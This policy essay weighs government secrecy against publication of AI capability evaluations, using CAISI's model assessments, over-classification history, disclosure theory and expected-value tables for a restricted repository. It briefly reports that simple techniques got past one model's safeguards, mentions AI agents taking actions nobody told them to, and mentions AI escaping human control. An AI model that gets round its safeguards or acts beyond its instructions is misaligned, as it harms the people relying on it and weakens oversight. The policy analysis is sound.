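A keeper who needs a restricted store can make it less worth stealing by deleting the technical details of each weakness once it is fixed, which keeps the store small. The keeper can also encrypt old entries and use Shamir's method to divide the key among five people, any three of whom can open the entries together. That wouldn't protect entries that users search every day, because the system needs the key to search them.

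## What do controls cost defenders, and when are they worth it?

Executive Order 14409, which led to Gold Eagle, also made part of the US government's testing of AI models secret. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026. It requires agencies to build a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in hacking and computer defence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the results determine which models count as "covered frontier models", a term the agencies had until 1 August to define. Developers can volunteer to let the government examine a new model for 30 days before other trusted partners get it.

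A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. CAISI, a small unit of the Commerce Department, had become the government's main tester of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's story, whose unnamed sources linked the instruction to fears that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

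Those fears are reasonable, but they concern the models rather than reports about them. A better argument for secrecy is that a classified test can use copies of real government networks, or weaknesses known only to intelligence agencies, so a score would also reveal something about the networks. A published list of covered models would also be an official ranking of the best hacking tools, but it would add little as long as developers announce such results themselves, as OpenAI did when it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical".

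The order's critics came from both parties. In a 26 June letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Republican senator Ted Budd agrees that the government must protect critical infrastructure and praises the National Security Agency (NSA), whose director decides when to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). But he argues that open findings help later researchers, and that CAISI's public tests of Chinese models helped businesses avoid unsafe ones. He asks officials to allow publication "to the extent possible", leaving that judgment to them.

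Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), was blunter. In a letter of 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), he asked the Commerce Secretary to justify blocking CAISI's reports. He also complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration had told it in its AI plan to publish such findings "as appropriate".

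### What CAISI has published since

In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research", in a story carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). That is too strong. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and NIST lists several items on its news page for CAISI that appeared after the reported halt:

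| Date in 2026 | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Downloadable Chinese model |
| 23 July | Assessment of Kimi K3, with AISI | Chinese model, about to become downloadable |
| 17 September | Assessment of GLM-5.3 | Downloadable Chinese model |
| October | Practices for handling incidents, with the NSA and CISA | AI agents that exceed their instructions |
| 24 November | Draft practices for uplift studies | Method |

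Only 38 days passed between the Journal's story and the GLM-5.2 assessment, which CAISI (2026) finished on 8 July and published nine days later. CAISI's partners have published too. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test of chemical risks that the data company Scale released in October. CAISSI is CAISI under a new name. Its mission, as stated on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, still includes leading "unclassified evaluations" of risky capabilities.

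The last assessment on the list devoted to an American model dates from late 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute, so the June instruction can't fully explain the lack of newer ones. The government may also have blocked reports that were never listed. Secrecy was already growing before the order. In May, CAISI agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). The Commerce Department later deleted the announcement without explanation, as The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* reported.

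This pattern is odd if the aim is to keep useful information from attackers. CAISI has reported publicly that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable downloadable model at its release, that its safeguards allow help with building exploits, and that people who run their own copy can bypass them anyway. That is close to what the Frontier Model Forum meant by an especially vulnerable model. The missing assessments concern American models that mostly run on their developers' computers, where the developer can still fix a weakness. There are innocent reasons for it, since defenders urgently need to know about a model that nobody can withdraw, and American companies hand over unreleased models in confidence. But withholding assessments of American products while publishing those of their Chinese rivals may also protect business interests.

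### What defenders lose

When an evaluator withholds a report, outsiders can't check or repeat the test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) runs to 21 pages, compares the model with named American ones, and puts its hacking ability at about the level of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. The text of UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is vaguer. On The Last Ones, AISI's earlier cyber range, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of 32 steps, and "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" averaged 28.5. Somebody planning a defence needs to know how individual models did. If there were two, for example, both might have reached 28.5, or one might have finished all 32 steps while the other stopped at 25.

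Even this assessment lets readers judge how firm a result is. Kimi K3 finished the whole range in 1 of 10 attempts, so readers can calculate a 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate, from less than 1 percent to about 45 percent. They couldn't calculate that interval if they were told only whether a model had passed a classified threshold.

Outside checking is especially valuable while testing methods are immature, as CAISI considers them to be. Its invitation to comment on draft guidelines, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible tests as "only beginning to emerge". Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported in June 2026 that confusion about how to measure AI risk was slowing preparations for AI-assisted attacks. Keeping test questions secret does improve tests,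 because developers may train their models on public questions, and the scores then mean little. But an evaluator can still publish the method, the number of attempts and the results.

Smaller defenders lose the most from vetting. A decision about access to a model, rather than to evidence, shows how. In June the government made Anthropic suspend access to its most capable models for about two weeks. It then let roughly 100 vetted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and SecureWorld's *Alert* says most of them came from the existing Project Glasswing list. Community water systems alone number about 50,000 in the United States. Vetting 100 recipients is practical, but they will mostly be organisations that officials already know. A small utility might never read a capability report itself, so its main loss may be that the consultant or trade body advising it can't get the reports.

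Attackers can download a model such as GLM-5.3 and try it. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, though they add that defenders can use the model's abilities too. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, but CAISI also rated the model highly for hacking. A hospital deciding whether to prepare for GLM-5.3 can hardly set up a cyber range to test it, so it needs somebody else's published results.

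Keeping assessments of the best closed models secret may delay adversaries. AISI estimates that downloadable models trail closed ones in hacking by 4 to 7 months, so an adversary without access to a closed model might have to wait about that long to measure similar abilities on a model it can download. Defenders who can't see the assessment lose the same months of preparation.

Secrecy also leads to duplicated work. Some officials complained to the Journal that the order gave a new group the job CAISI was already doing. The Congressional Research Service lists two overlapping tasks, one led by the NSA and one by the Treasury, and includes NIST only in the second. It also finds the roles in benchmarking unclear. CAISI can't easily afford waste, since its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two tests of the same model can be a useful check on each other,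 but only if the testers compare results, which classification makes harder.

### Watching the testers

Controls on publication also weaken public oversight. According to ABC News, two former officials said the government had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office, and critics feared that officials might alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the industry. Others thought closer ties might bring CAISI more money. If CAISI publishes its methods and results, outside experts have some chance of noticing an altered finding.

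The Associated Press compared CAISI with the federal agency that crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. The comparison is fair about the public benefit, but it leaves out the main difficulty that AI capability reports, unlike crash-test results, could help someone cause harm. Congress can examine classified findings in private, which protects against some abuses, but the members who see the findings can't share them with voters or outside experts.

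The order's framework for voluntary testing has also been secret. In September, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the non-profit Protect Democracy was suing to see it. The government soon released 132 pages, but in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the blogger Gary Marcus (2026) called the framework only "very partly" revealed. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group. Judges rarely overturn such refusals, so a lawsuit is a weak substitute for routine publication.

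The government expects more openness from developers. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. The last practice is to share information publicly.

### How much do governments over-classify?

Officials can lose their careers for classifying too little but rarely suffer for classifying too much, so a new classified process will probably cover more than it needs to.

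Experienced insiders have long thought that much classified information doesn't need to be classified. In 1970 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, suggested that the amount of classified scientific and technical information could be cut by perhaps 90 percent. At a House hearing in 2004, Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, estimated that about half of all classified information didn't need to be. William Leonard, then director of the Information Security Oversight Office, thought the share might be higher. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, said that three quarters of the classified material he read for the commission didn't need to be classified.

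These figures are impressions, not results from random samples, but the people who gave them had read a great deal of classified material and had little reason to exaggerate. An appeals panel has also reviewed disputed documents since 1996 and has released at least part of most of them. That record overstates the problem, because people tend to appeal over the documents that look least dangerous.

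ISOO estimated that protecting secrets cost the US government more than $18 billion in 2017, though much of that went on guarding material that really was sensitive. A missed warning can matter more than the expense. In August 2001 the FBI arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, an al-Qaeda member who was taking flying lessons, and did not publicise it. The 9/11 Commission thought publicity might have derailed the plot, and a captured planner told interrogators that its leader would have called off the attacks if he had known of the arrest. This is only one case, seen in hindsight, but it shows that publishing a fact can help defend against an attack.

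The 1970 task force also thought others would probably learn technical secrets within five years, and perhaps within one. Secrets about AI capabilities seem unlikely to last even a year, because downloadable models catch up in months.

### When does disclosure help defenders?

Computer scientists like to say that there is no security through obscurity, and soldiers that loose lips sink ships. In a 2004 article, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the law professor Peter Swire tried to work out when each is right. Swire asks how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases:

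| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military secrets: withhold | Information sharing: give it to chosen defenders |
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: publish, with little at stake | Open source: publish |

A repository of plain test scores is probably more like open source, while a table of unfixed weaknesses is probably more like information sharing. Vetting is the natural control only for the table.

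Swire then explains that secrecy loses value when there are many attacks and attackers learn from each one and share what they learn. A pit covered with leaves may stop the first attacker, but it won't stop the tenth if earlier attackers have described it. Secrecy keeps more of its value when the first attempt is likely to fail, or when defenders can change the defence between attempts.

Suppose each attempt has a 10 percent chance of exposing a secret, and attackers share what they find. After one attempt the secret has a 90 percent chance of surviving. After 20 it has

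0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12,

or about 12 percent. Anyone can try a downloadable model thousands of times, so keeping quiet about how well it hacks will achieve very little. A developer that hosts its own model can change the safeguards and ban accounts between attempts, so details of a current weakness are more worth hiding. In biology a single attack could be catastrophic, which leaves attackers fewer chances to learn and makes secrecy more useful.

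The weakness of Swire's model is that somebody has to judge how much a disclosure would help defenders before choosing a column in its table. A disclosure helps defenders only if they can act on it. A software company can usually fix a flaw once it knows about it, but if nobody can fix the flaw, or the fix takes ten years, the same disclosure may belong with military secrets.

### Is evidence about AI like a software flaw?

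Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe developed this objection in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They warn AI researchers against simply borrowing the habits of software security, where disclosure often favours defence. They argue that whether publishing research reduces misuse depends on facts that differ between fields, such as whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can understand and apply it. Factors for defenders include how many people would start looking for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to spread.

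A software company can write a fix and send it to millions of computers. Fake text or video exploits people's trust, which can't be fixed with an update. Other AI misuse may fall between these two in how hard it is to defend against. A city can screen orders for DNA or stock medical supplies, but this takes time and money.

The argument has become stronger since 2020 in that some AI models now find software flaws faster than companies can fix them. But attackers can also now ask a model to explain a paper that would once have been too difficult for them. This makes them better at using knowledge, but it also weakens the argument, because withholding one explanation protects less.

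This argument seems weaker when applied to capability reports, because Shevlane and Dafoe were mainly discussing research that could give people a new ability. AISI's report on Zero Energy gave nobody the ability to break into a network, because the models already had it and OpenAI had already released one or both of them to customers. Withholding the report would have removed the warning without removing the ability. When a problem has no solution yet, secrecy also hides it from people who might find one. This objection is much less convincing for reports that describe how testers drew out a model's best performance, since those can give a reader something new.

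### The case for sharing capability evidence

Paul Christiano made perhaps the most direct case for publishing capability evidence in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. Christiano founded the research centre where ARC Evals began, and later became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. He supports sharing test tasks, results for particular AI agents, descriptions of their strengths and weaknesses, and even small improvements in how to build them. He argues that this significantly lowers the risk from powerful AI, although it may also attract investment and speed up progress.

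Christiano argues that better public understanding helps companies and governments see danger coming and agree on precautions before a crisis. He also argues that the resulting acceleration of agents built from language models is roughly neutral, or may even be good. Such agents work through tasks in written steps that people can read, so they are easier to supervise than an equally capable system whose reasoning is hidden. If developers neglected agents now, unused potential would build up in the underlying models, and someone could later release it in one sudden jump.

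The strongest objection is that the benefit depends on people acting on the evidence, while the acceleration happens regardless. Auto-GPT, whose creator took inspiration from a safety test, may be an example, and the same worry lay behind Anthropic's redactions to METR's report. The essay also dates from a time when agents failed at most long tasks. Showing that an agent could almost run an errand warned people at little risk, but showing that one can break into a hardened company network for $50 may interest criminals as well as regulators. Christiano was also mostly concerned with AI systems that escape human control, and the balance could be different for deliberate misuse.

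The reply doesn't refute the argument as it applies to a repository. Published reports have already attracted most of the investment they will attract, and collecting them mainly adds understanding. Rival developers employ people to read system cards, but a regulator with three staff may not have the time. If Christiano is right about the value of understanding, collecting public reports is one of the cheapest ways to increase understanding.

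### A decision for an invented repository

These theories identify what matters but don't give an answer for a particular repository. Suppose a keeper has to choose between opening a repository to everyone and vetting its users. A successful attack would do 10,000 units of harm. Vetting loses 15 units of defensive benefit a year, because some defenders never apply, some wait months and some can't check the results. Openness is better when

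(extra yearly chance of attack) × 10,000 < 15,

so it breaks even at 0.15 percentage points.

If openness raises the yearly chance of attack by 0.1 percentage points, its expected harm is 10 units and openness is better by 5. If it raises the chance by 0.2 points, the expected harm is 20 units and vetting is better by 5. These increases amount to one extra attack every 1,000 years and one every 500, and no expert can reliably tell those rates apart.

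Doubling or halving any other input can reverse the answer as well:

| Harm from an attack | Benefit lost to vetting | Break-even | At 0.1 points | At 0.2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15 | 0.15 points | Open | Vet |
| 5,000 | 15 | 0.30 points | Open | Open |
| 20,000 | 15 | 0.075 points | Vet | Vet |
| 10,000 | 30 | 0.30 points | Open | Open |
| 10,000 | 7.5 | 0.075 points | Vet | Vet |

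Watching for attacks won't show whether openness raises the yearly chance of one by more than the break-even figure of 0.15 percentage points. Even after twenty years without an attack, the yearly chance could still be as high as 14 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, more than 90 times the break-even figure. If the chance of attack were 1 percent a year without openness, a study would need roughly 74,000 years of observation with openness, and as many without, to have a good chance of detecting a rise of 0.15 points.

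A small chance of being badly wrong can also decide the matter. Suppose the keeper is 90 percent sure that openness adds only 0.05 points, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it adds 1.5. The average is

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.195 points,

so vetting wins, even though the keeper thinks openness would probably have been the better choice. An honest keeper could reach the opposite answer by thinking the bad case half as likely.

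Some of the calculation is less arbitrary than it looks. Vetting prevents only the harm that an adversary couldn't cause without the repository. Suppose the complete collection would raise the yearly chance of attack by 0.5 points, but an adversary's AI agent could rebuild it 82 percent of the time, as in the earlier example. Vetting then prevents only

0.18 × 0.5 = 0.09 points,

which is worth 9 units, and openness wins. A keeper can't measure attacks, but can measure this. Give a few capable people an AI agent and a week, ask them to rebuild the repository from public sources, and see what they miss.

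### Splitting the collection

A keeper doesn't have to treat everything alike. Suppose openness adds 0.2 points in all, so that opening the whole repository is worse than vetting it. But plain scores provide 14 of the 15 units of defensive benefit and add only 0.02 points of risk. A table of unfixed weaknesses provides the other unit and adds 0.18 points. Compared with vetting everything, the yearly results are:

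| Choice | Benefit kept | Expected harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vet everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open everything | 15 | 20 | −5 |
| Open the scores, vet the weaknesses | 14 | 2 | +12 |

Opening the scores and restricting the weaknesses does much better than either simple policy, and the result is far less sensitive to small errors in the estimates. Opening the scores would remain worthwhile unless their risk were at least seven times the estimate. This comparison assumes that the two risks add. If most of the danger comes from reading the scores and the weaknesses together, restricting the weaknesses removes that danger too, as long as nobody can find them elsewhere.

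### Who should have to prove it?

When small errors can reverse the answer to whether a control is worth it, the side that has to prove its case will usually lose, so the choice of who carries the burden of proof often decides the outcome. Almost every repository will close if its keeper must prove that openness is safe, whereas almost all will open if officials must prove that openness is dangerous.

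One argument for putting it on the side of openness is that a keeper can open a vetted repository later, but can't recall the copies of an open one. Suppose opening would either gain 10 units a year or lose 10, with equal probability. Opening at once has an expected value of zero over ten years. A keeper who waits a year, learns which is true and opens only in the good case can expect

0.5 × 9 × 10 = 45 units.

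But this works only if the keeper uses the year to find out. Most restrictions have no test attached and no end date, so waiting gains nothing and defenders go without the restricted material for as long as the restrictions last.

Another argument for controls is that the harm could be enormous, but greater harm also makes defenders' work more valuable, because much of its benefit consists of attacks they prevent. If an attack did a million units of harm and vetting still lost defenders only 15 units of benefit, the break-even would fall to 0.0015 points, and nobody could ever show that openness was safe enough. But the benefit to defenders would not stay fixed. In the original example, they would gain 15 units by lowering the yearly chance of attack by 0.15 points. Against the million-unit attack, which is a hundred times worse, the same reduction is worth 1,500 units, and the break-even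 is 0.15 points again.

It makes sense for the burden of proof to depend on the kind of material. For scores that publishers have already released, anyone who wants restrictions should have to show what the collection reveals or how much work it saves an adversary. Restrictions are fairly certain to hurt defenders, who can't refute a vague claim about what someone might learn by combining the scores. For unfixed weaknesses and expert rankings that exist nowhere else, whoever holds them should have to show that publication helps defenders enough to justify the risk, because a mistake gives attackers something new and can't be undone.

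The same division would suit CAISI. It could publish scores for American models once they are on sale and withhold details of weaknesses that the developer hasn't fixed. For each omission, it could state what kind of information it withheld and when it will reconsider, as METR listed the evidence that Anthropic removed. Someone outside the agency with the right clearance could then check whether CAISI had met Budd's standard of "to the extent possible".
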